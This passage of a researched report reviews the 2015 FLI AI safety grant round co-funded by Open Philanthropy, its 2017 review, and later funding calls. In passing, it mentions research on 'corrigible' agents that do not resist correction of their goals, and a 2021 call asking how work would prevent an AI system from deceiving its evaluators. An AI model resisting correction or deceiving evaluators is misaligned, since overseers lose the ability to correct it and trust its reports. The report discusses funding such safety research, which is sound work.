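In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 objects seen from a car set off the alarm, and an estimated 100 of the 1,000 are unfamiliar. If 6 percent of familiar objects in the training data set it off, about 54 of the 900 familiar objects here would be expected to do the same. The other 96 alarms must come from unfamiliar objects, so the system is catching about 96 percent of them. To catch 99 percent, it has to lower the alarm's threshold.

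The guarantee holds if the estimate is too high, because the system then lowers the threshold further than necessary. An estimate that is too low can make a poor detector look adequate. The sample must also resemble the data the system will encounter later, and a threshold low enough to catch nearly everything may cause many false alarms. The system must still choose a safe response after it detects something unfamiliar. For example, a car that brakes hard for a strange object on an icy road may cause the accident that braking was meant to prevent.

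Percy Liang's related project at Stanford, described by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, received $255,160. Liang proposed to train models to work under any of a family of conditions, not only those in their training data, and to detect when their assumptions had failed and fall back on something safe. One of the resulting papers, by Khani and colleagues, describes a program that answers only when every model consistent with its training data gives the same answer. If the right model is among them, the program's answers are always correct, but it may often decline to answer.

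Dietterich has kept working on the subject. In his 2024 conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, he reviewed what researchers had learned about it since 2016, including how to detect anomalies with deep learning. Liang has largely moved on to language models. His Stanford HAI profile, *Percy Liang*, lists robustness among his past topics and gives open models and rigorous benchmarking as his current focus. His Stanford publications page includes a 2025 paper, written with Steinhardt and many others, on how to build sound tests for AI agents.

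### Mathematical foundations

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for the most theoretical of the larger projects. The proposal compared MIRI's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation governing rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket that could reach space. MIRI would similarly look for simple models and formal definitions of safe behavior before powerful AI existed. One aim was a better model of a "corrigible" agent, which has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals.

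The best-known paper from this work, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, a topic the proposal had not listed. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, a reasoner may have a program's full code but not know its output until the program has run. The paper gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time.

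Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explained the idea with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 percent, anyone can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader whose strategy is reasonably fast to compute can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

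This condition has many consequences. For example, if the decimal digits of π behave as if they were random, one in ten statements of the form "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" is true. If the market kept pricing shares in these statements at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling them forever and make an average of 20 cents on each as the digits became known, so the price must eventually settle near 10 cents. Similarly, if a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader could buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. That matters for MIRI's larger aim because a system that redesigns itself needs some way to trust its own reasoning.

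The condition's weakness is that it concerns only the long run. A market could have absurd prices for a million days and still satisfy it, as long as the prices improved afterwards. The condition is more a definition of good reasoning under limited computing power than a method anyone could use to build an AI system.

FLI also funded a direct critic of this approach. Bas Steunebrink's team at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650. The team argued in its proposal that proofs about self-improving machines need such unrealistic assumptions that they end up "not proving much at all." It wanted machines to change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that held up in practice. But testing can catch a dangerous change only if the danger appears while someone can still undo it.

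### Policy, forecasting and weapons

The $1.5 million policy center, a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom, was to do its work well before AI surpassed human abilities. The reasoning was that some safety measures might take decades to put in place. Its early work included a paper by Bostrom on the strategic effects of openness in AI development and a workshop whose participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda. Katja Grace of MIRI received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project to forecast when human-level AI might arrive. She was comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers, and collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress to judge how likely a sudden jump in AI was. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should require. Governments had adopted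 the phrase in international discussions without agreeing on what it meant. Roff also planned a free public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, showing which functions were already automatic and how people kept control of them.

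## Judging the grant: the 2017 review and the lessons drawn

Open Philanthropy published its review of the grant in April 2017, a year and a half into the projects. It relied mostly on Lempel, who was no longer a program officer, and Dewey, who was by then its program officer for AI risk. They had first-year reports from grantees but did not evaluate the projects in depth. They mostly avoided naming projects, because a rough impression could damage someone's reputation. FLI's staff read the review before it was published.

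This was enough to find out whether well-informed people were disappointed with the early work. It was too early to tell whether the research would help make advanced AI safe, and because the verdicts have no names attached, nobody else can compare them with the teams' papers. Dewey and Lempel were also judging a process they had helped to run. A stronger test would have compared how many teams just above and just below the cutoff were still working on AI safety a few years later. Open Philanthropy had seen all the proposals and could have reported totals without names, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy and FLI appears to have published an assessment of the grant.

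### What the grant added

Open Philanthropy's contribution is best measured by the roughly eight projects that had been below the bar for funding, because the round would have gone ahead on Musk's money alone. The number would be smaller if the panel would otherwise have trimmed other budgets to fit some of them in. Eight project grants of average size would have cost $1.19 million, close to the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy provided. Dividing credit by share of funding would instead give it about six of the 37 projects, since it provided about 16.5 percent of the $7,186,000 available.

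Open Philanthropy judged from the first-year reports that six of the eight added projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It gave no such count for the other 29 projects, so readers can't tell whether the added ones did worse.

Near the end of the first round, Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and ten of them advanced. Staff believed, but were not certain, that those ten would not have advanced without him. The panel funded four of the ten and rejected four. The other two either withdrew or were turned down at the final stage, but staff did not record which in their notes.

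Open Philanthropy took the four awards as a sign that Amodei's presence on the panel had helped. Four out of ten is respectable for proposals that had nearly been rejected in the first round, though it is a little below the rate for the other finalists, about 33 out of 65. But Amodei was on the panel that made the awards, so they are not an independent check on his judgment.

Open Philanthropy did not say how many of Amodei's four proposals were also among the eight below the bar, so its money and its adviser together could have determined whether anywhere from eight to 12 projects were funded. Even 12 would not mean 12 extra projects, because any of Amodei's proposals that won a share of Musk's money displaced another proposal, and the gain was only the difference in quality between the two.

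### How staff rated the projects

Staff also sorted many of the 37 projects into groups:

| Group | Projects | Staff's view |
|---|---|---|
| Especially good for the growth of the field | 4 | Dewey's personal judgment |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly; unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them directly; some might have happened anyway |
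| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both itself |

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. The groups cover at most 29 projects, since some projects may belong to more than one group, and staff published no opinion of the others.

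Thirteen of the 37 projects therefore got clearly favorable ratings, though Dewey had fairly low confidence in these ratings. That could be a good result for the first round in a new field, where a few successes may be worth more than all the other projects combined. It is less helpful for judging Open Philanthropy's contribution, because staff did not say how many of the 13 were among the eight projects below the bar. The grant was a bargain if most of them were, but if none were, Open Philanthropy's money went to projects that its own staff found less impressive.

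The ratings also count projects, not dollars. Bostrom's policy center alone received more than a fifth of the money, and it isn't clear whether staff grouped it with the policy projects, the effective altruism projects, or neither.

Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts, is an example of work that "might have happened anyway." It was already running on $8,700 from FHI, which lasted until September 2015. FLI's grant paid for another year, and the two grants together let the project keep a part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts then told its supporters that it no longer urgently needed money. FLI's grant may have kept the project going, or it may have spared other donors the expense.

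### Papers and workshops

To give a rough idea of how many researchers had encountered AI safety, Open Philanthropy cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives the same numbers. Its earlier *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) lists 45 "scientific publications," with no mention of peer review.

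The Future of Life Institute has a numbered list of exactly 43 publications on its page about the program, and the list does not support the description "peer-reviewed." Eight of the 43 entries give no peer-reviewed venue. They include Bostrom's technical report on openness, several preprints from MIRI, and a paper with no venue at all. Another seven are workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review. That leaves 28 at main conferences or symposia or in journals. (A missing venue doesn't prove that nobody reviewed a paper, and some of the preprints may have passed review elsewhere.)

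One of the eight, a technical report on self-improving machines, cannot be a result of the competition because Reykjavik University issued it in 2013, two years before the grants. FLI left it out of the 42-entry annotated list in its annual report but kept the total of 43 on the page of headline figures.

Five more papers were in the main program of AAAI, a large AI conference held in February 2016. The grants had started only five months earlier, and conferences choose their papers well in advance, so the teams had probably done much of the work before the grants began. FLI's money may have helped them finish it. A count of publications in a grant's first year tends to include research that was already under way.

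The workshop figure is even less precise. In the text of the annual report, the Future of Life Institute said its grants had funded 15 workshops and grantees had taken part in more than 60 workshops and conferences. Its online list of participation includes a colloquium at CERN, panels at Davos and several TEDx talks. Three of the listed talks, two by Francesca Rossi and one by Wellman, took place between April and June 2015, before FLI announced the awards.

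Some of the events were clearly useful for building a field. MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in 2016 that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Open Philanthropy singled out a workshop on reliable machine learning that Steinhardt helped organize at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in June 2016. One of the organizers wrote afterwards that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions." Both opinions come from interested parties, since Steinhardt was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy. But a workshop at ICML reached people who would not have come to an event about AI risk, which is what Open Philanthropy had wanted its money to do.

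### Effects on public funders and the press

Open Philanthropy also looked for effects beyond the grantees. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had invited proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, and Russell had urged it to include language similar to FLI's. Staff understood that an NSF program director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. They did not know whether FLI's grant competition had also played a part. The letter came out before the competition opened and months before Open Philanthropy offered money, so this is better evidence of the Puerto Rico conference's influence than of the grant's.

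The link to DARPA is weaker. Staff thought its program on "explainable artificial intelligence" might be related to interest in the competition, but said they had no specific information about a causal connection. The military has its own reasons to want systems that can explain their decisions to their users. Staff also had the impression that press coverage of AI risk had become more accurate and sympathetic, but could not say how much the competition had contributed.

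Open Philanthropy thought its own money had probably added relatively little, since all this would have come mainly from Musk's gift and FLI's work.

### Lempel's verdict

Lempel concluded that the benefits of taking part were worth the $1,186,000. He was less confident that they were worth the large amount of time he had spent.

The effects of the grant money are hard to separate from those of people's involvement. Several of the effects that staff could trace most directly to Open Philanthropy came from people rather than money: Amodei's support for particular proposals, Lempel's work on budgets, and the complaints that advisers passed on to FLI, such as some applicants' worries about who was on the review panel. FLI might have accepted some of this help without a grant, but the prospect of one had given Open Philanthropy its place in the process. The grant total also leaves out staff time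 that a program officer could have spent looking for other grants instead of rearranging another donor's budgets.

Staff mentioned two other possible benefits, with less confidence. Lempel and Dewey had got to know each other, and Amodei may have become more involved in AI safety. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Nobody can say whether the grant affected his career, but even a small effect could have mattered more than most of the projects, for better or worse.

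### The lessons staff drew

Open Philanthropy drew two main lessons in 2015, both about communication. It had expected more time to review FLI's press release but had never told FLI, which caused a fairly serious misunderstanding when the announcement was due. Open Philanthropy called this its own mistake and resolved to agree on announcements earlier. It also decided that when it ran a competition in an academic field, it would ask people from that field to check the application process and the messages to applicants before they went out.

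The lessons of 2017 were more about substance. Staff had become more worried about proposals that address AI safety in name but continue work the researchers would have done anyway, though they gave no examples. FLI's publication list shows how hard such cases are to recognize. Four of the 43 entries come from Stefano Ermon's project and are about faster or more accurate methods for sampling, counting and inference. According to FLI's notes, such methods could make AI systems easier to verify. That may well be true, but a team with no interest in safety could have written the same papers. To tell the difference, a funder would have to know what the team had planned to do without the grant.

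Staff also concluded that academics such as Russell could have more influence than they had assumed over what research the NSF and DARPA request. If so, supporting one well-placed professor might redirect public money worth much more than the grant, although the NSF case was essentially the only evidence.

The third lesson concerned the length of the grants. Most projects were meant to last several years, but because of how FLI received its money, grantees got a series of one-year grants. This made it harder to plan research, hire people and get university approval for either. Open Philanthropy considered the problem minor. It would have mattered most to a team that wanted to take on a doctoral student, who needs several years of support.

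Staff were also surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than staff would expect a single graduate student to cost. Their surprise is a little odd, since Open Philanthropy had reported in 2015 that FLI was pushing budgets down. Researchers may have had other grants, as Russell did, or may have promised more than they could deliver. Staff planned to find out which but do not seem to have published an answer.

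### Later grants to FLI and Russell

Open Philanthropy kept funding FLI, giving it $100,000 for general support in March 2016 and citing the Puerto Rico conference and an "unexpectedly high number of strong proposals" in the 2015 round. Open Philanthropy was less sure about FLI's plans for a news service and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, and doubted that FLI would be as effective outside AI.

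In May 2017, a month after the review, Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000, which it said was mainly for a new call for technical research on AI risk. Staff evidently thought the format worth repeating. The *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) announced the new program for 2018. Open Philanthropy then committed $250,000 over two years. This matches the lesson about multi-year grants, but the money was for FLI's own operations, and Open Philanthropy did not connect the grant to that lesson.

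Open Philanthropy made the largest related grant in 2016, before the review. It gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. This was roughly ten times Russell's annual funding from FLI, if that grant lasted three years. Open Philanthropy argued that successful efforts to build a field very commonly included new academic centers, and that long-term support would help Russell recruit.

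For the Berkeley grant, staff also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The public writeup of the FLI grant contains no comparable forecast, which is one reason the 2017 review is hard to score.

### Open Philanthropy's own calls for proposals

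In 2021 Open Philanthropy ran its own competition for research on aligning deep learning systems, which means getting them to try to do what their designers intended. In August, two months before the launch, it posted a draft of the call on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the area, and asked for comments on everything from its structure to its description of the risks. Staff had resolved to do something similar in 2015. But many of the site's readers already worked on alignment, while the applicants confused by FLI's call included academics new to the subject.

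Open Philanthropy's draft set a limit of $750,000 and a deadline of December 1. The final call raised the limit to $1 million and extended the deadline to January 10, 2022. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the comments had led to either change. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists Steinhardt and Evans, both from the 2015 round, as co-authors of separate parts of the final text.

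The 2021 call also dealt more directly with relabeled research. Applicants had to explain how a successful result would help prevent specific failures, such as an AI system deceiving the people who evaluate it. Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine these explanations critically. Grantees had to report every six months, whereas FLI had asked for yearly reports.

The call led to $15.7 million in grants. Nearly all of the 23 recipients that Open Philanthropy names worked at universities. At least three had a connection to the 2015 round. Wellman had won a grant in it, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was the first author of the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and David Krueger had attended one of the 2016 workshops. These connections are consistent with the competition having built a field, but three people are weak evidence that it did.

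Open Philanthropy opened its next large technical call in early 2025, with plans to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research listed 21 research areas, with a separate guide to the work it sought in each. Open Philanthropy also identified the topics it most wanted to fund and those where it would set a high bar. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar *Request for Proposals* on AI governance until January 2026.

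| | 2015 competition | 2021 call | 2025 technical call | Governance call, closed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size of grant | $100,000 to $500,000 for a project | Up to $1 million | $50,000 to $5 million | $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant |
| Usual length | Up to 3 years | Up to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years for a project | 1 to 2 years for a first grant |
| First step | Summary of 300 to 500 words | Proposal of 2 to 5 pages | 300 words | Form that takes up to an hour |

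The budgets are now much more realistic than those of FLI's projects. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving suggested that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders first. FLI's seven projects on policy and related subjects had received, on average, about $103,000 each over their full duration.

Overhead rules have become stricter but clearer. FLI let universities take 15 percent of the grant for overhead, or about $17,600 for every $100,000 of direct research costs. Open Philanthropy's 2025 limit was 10 percent of direct costs, or $10,000 for the same research. FLI had left unclear how universities could meet its limit, but Open Philanthropy explained that a university that waives overhead on gifts could ask to receive the money as a gift.

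Narrower calls for proposals give up some of the breadth that staff liked in FLI's competition. A list of 21 topics makes it harder to relabel unrelated work, but it also depends more on the funder's judgment, and Open Philanthropy admitted that its list favored areas its own evaluators knew well. It accepted some proposals outside the list but gave them lower priority. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training program MATS, says that staff and trainees gather opinions from many outside people for future calls.

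Coefficient Giving has also become more explicit about what it will not fund. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a June 2026 funding call, worth $10 million to $30 million, on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries. Applicants read near the top that the call does not cover building new AI tools for particular health problems.

None of these documents mentions the FLI grant, and any funder with ten more years of experience might have made the same changes. Coefficient Giving came closest to echoing Lempel's doubts when it closed the governance call in January 2026. It said it was happy with the grants so far and expected to give more to AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves and less on the call.
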